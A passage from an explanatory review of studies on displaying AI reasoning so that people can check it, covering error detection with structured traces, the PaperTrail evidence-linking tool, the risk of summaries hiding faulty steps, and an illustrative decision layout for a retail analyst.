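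The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because nine of every ten solutions contained an error, and a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The second column is better evidence, because a student can't easily find the wrong step just by suspecting everything. For someone deciding whether to redo an analysis, rejecting correct reasoning is the mistake that wastes the most time, but the experiment barely measured how often each format led to it, since every student saw only one correct solution.

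It is also unclear which features helped. All three interactive formats kept the problem next to the solution, listed the problem's main facts and gave each quantity its own colour. Plain text had none of these features. The interactive formats did not differ significantly in how many solutions people judged correctly, so the features they shared may explain most of the benefit. If so, a company could get much of that benefit by placing the relevant data beside the reasoning, without building a graph.

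More structured reasoning does not always help readers find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to compare six formats of reasoning from GPT-5. All the traces had the right final answer, but some contained a single inserted error. Participants preferred formats that started with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in simple step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they raised more false alarms about correct reasoning, and they reported high trust in the reasoning and little willingness to check it.

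The two studies may not conflict. Zhou and colleagues kept the solution the same and made each step easier to compare with the problem. A plan adds text for the reader to check, and it may make the steps below it seem better supported than they are.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) extends the idea of checkable steps. Each step includes its goal, the facts it relies on and its result, and clicking on it highlights the earlier steps it uses. A reader who finds a mistake can correct that step, and the model redoes the work from there. This could reduce the work of repairing an answer as well as checking it. Users rated the format more useful and easier to use than an ordinary trace, but the results from Lim and colleagues suggest that such ratings are not proof that people find more errors.

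### Linking claims to evidence

A maths problem contains everything the reader needs to check the answer, but in most office work the evidence is in other documents. PaperTrail, the tool that matches an AI's claims with evidence from research papers, highlights each claim in an answer so that the reader can click on it to see the matching claim and evidence. Red cards list relevant claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows what share of the relevant claims it included.

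In the experiment, 26 NASA scientists and engineers edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on papers about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler display. The simpler display also linked to sources, since clicking a sentence opened the passage behind it. The experiment compared two ways of linking to sources, so it does not show what happens without such links.

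Trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler display. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people left unchanged, on a scale where 1 means no edits. Reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler display, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants also rated PaperTrail less usable, at 4.48 compared with 5.05.

More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. The researchers had advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a question not on its prepared list. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others complained that the screen was cluttered and that they could read only a line or two at a time.

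The measure of reliance is also weak because it counts changed words, so a person who corrected one crucial figure would appear to have relied on the draft almost completely. The researchers did not score whether the edits removed errors, and some participants may have left text alone because they had checked it and found it correct. *PaperTrail* is therefore good evidence that a detailed display can make people more sceptical without making them rewrite more, but weak evidence that they accepted wrong claims.

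The matching software can also make mistakes. In a separate test, it found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked in one set of biomedical abstracts, but only 62% of the claims in another collection, for which an AI model had produced the reference list. A reader who treats the red cards as a complete list of omissions may overlook one that the software missed.

### When a summary hides the faulty step

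An overview can hide the detail the reader needs to see. In the November returns example, the full trace might contain the line "add up the quantity column for returned orders". A summarising model might turn this into "Counted the products returned in November". That matches what the analyst asked for, so the analyst would have no reason to open the full trace, which is the only place where the mistake is visible.

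Suppose half of all readers open the detail, about the share who asked for reasons in the rental experiment, and then find the wrong step 85% of the time, like the students who used the graph. By this rough estimate, only about 43% of readers would catch the error. The true figure could well be lower, because those students had been asked to look for errors and had everything they needed on the screen.

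ReTrace reduces the risk by keeping the original text two clicks away, but the reader has to choose to open it. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose putting warnings in the overview itself. They recommend that a summary show how many steps it replaces and list any disagreements the model left unresolved. In their design, the software should not merge two conflicting statements from a trace into one fluent sentence. They also suggest directing readers first to uncertain steps that many later conclusions depend on. They have not yet tested whether the design improves decisions.

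*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a similar display called ReasonDiag. It draws the steps along a line, marks those that appear wrong or uncertain, and shows how an error spreads to later steps. Clicking a wrong step opens an explanation of the problem. This would save the reader from guessing which summary to open, if the software marks the right steps. If it misses an error, the lack of a mark may reassure the reader, just as the lung radiologists sometimes felt reassured when their tool also found nothing.

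Some products have no original reasoning text to open. According to Conklin and North, OpenAI's hosted interface gives developers only summaries of a model's reasoning, while the interfaces for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 provide the text. Where only a summary is available, Conklin and North recommend that the display say so plainly and not generate a substitute. An analyst who needs more detail has to look at the data, the code and the sources, which are usually better than the reasoning for checking a single answer.

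### An example of a layout

The following layout is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole. An analyst at an online retailer has asked an AI assistant whether to keep ordering a particular kettle.

| Part of the display | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Answer | Stop ordering the kettle. |
| Deciding facts | Customers returned 36 of the 240 kettles sold in November, or 15% (link to those rows of the order file). Company policy is to stop ordering any product with a return rate above 10% (link to the policy). |
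| Not checked | Whether the warehouse recorded every return under the right product. |
| What would change the answer | If at least 12 of the 36 returns were for other products, the rate would be 10% or lower. |
| On request | The full reasoning trace, in labelled parts, with corrections and unresolved doubts marked. |

Suppose the analyst remembers that the warehouse entered 15 returned toasters as kettles. The true return rate is then 21 out of 240, or 8.75%, and the analyst can reject the recommendation without redoing the analysis. An analyst who doesn't know about the mistake can open the order rows and count the returns. If this takes three minutes and the whole analysis takes 30, checking saves time as long as the tool is right more than 10% of the time, assuming the check catches every error.

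Showing the deciding facts has the best support. Selected passages worked in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, and the maths students did better with the facts beside the solution. Putting the 10% limit next to the 15% helps the reader interpret the figure, much as last year's results did for Zara's franchise managers. PaperTrail's users had more evidence than they had time to read, which is a reason to keep the list short.

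The evidence for putting the answer at the top is indirect. The experts who tried ReTrace looked at summaries first, and many of the people predicting student results spent only seconds on an explanation, so anything important needs to be near the top. None of these experiments compared putting the answer first with putting the facts first, which might leave readers freer to form their own view.

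The line on what the assistant did not check is untested, but it addresses a known problem. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, readers found omissions the hardest flaw to notice. PaperTrail's red cards come closest to such a line, but the researchers tested them together with the rest of the display. The model would also have to list only important omissions. If every recommendation came with the same ten routine caveats, analysts would soon stop reading them, as clinicians did with the sepsis alerts.

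Two studies give some support for stating what would change the answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tested warning notes, and Palod and colleagues tested arguments for and against an answer. Those texts gave reasons for doubt, but neither study gave people a specific threshold such as "12 of the 36 returns". A threshold should be more useful because the analyst can compare it with a known fact, but that is a prediction.

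ReTrace supports dividing the full trace into labelled parts, at least for readers who want to understand the model's approach. The rental experiment suggests that many people will never open the trace, so the layout puts everything needed for the decision above it. Readers can open the trace when the facts look wrong or the stakes justify a longer check.

### Whether professionals keep using such displays

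None of these experiments measured lasting use at work. The ReTrace sessions took about an hour, the maths students reviewed ten solutions, and the NASA staff completed two editing tasks on papers the researchers chose. Only the NASA study had professional participants, and they were not using the tool for their own projects.

A single-session study could underestimate or overestimate the benefit of these displays. People might get faster once they know the screen, as PaperTrail predicts, or they might stop opening the detail once the novelty wears off. The five-year hospital study of blood-clot detection shows that habits can change a lot after the first year, but that tool pointed to a place on a scan and did not display written reasoning.

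Conklin and North plan to compare ordinary chat, chat with the raw reasoning, and their own workspace, and to report separately how often people accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. That would fill an important gap left by ReTrace, but they plan to recruit general chatbot users. To learn whether a display stops analysts from redoing good work, a company would have to give it to a randomly chosen half of its analysts for several months. It could compare how often each half rebuilt an analysis, how long that took, and whether the tool's answer was right.
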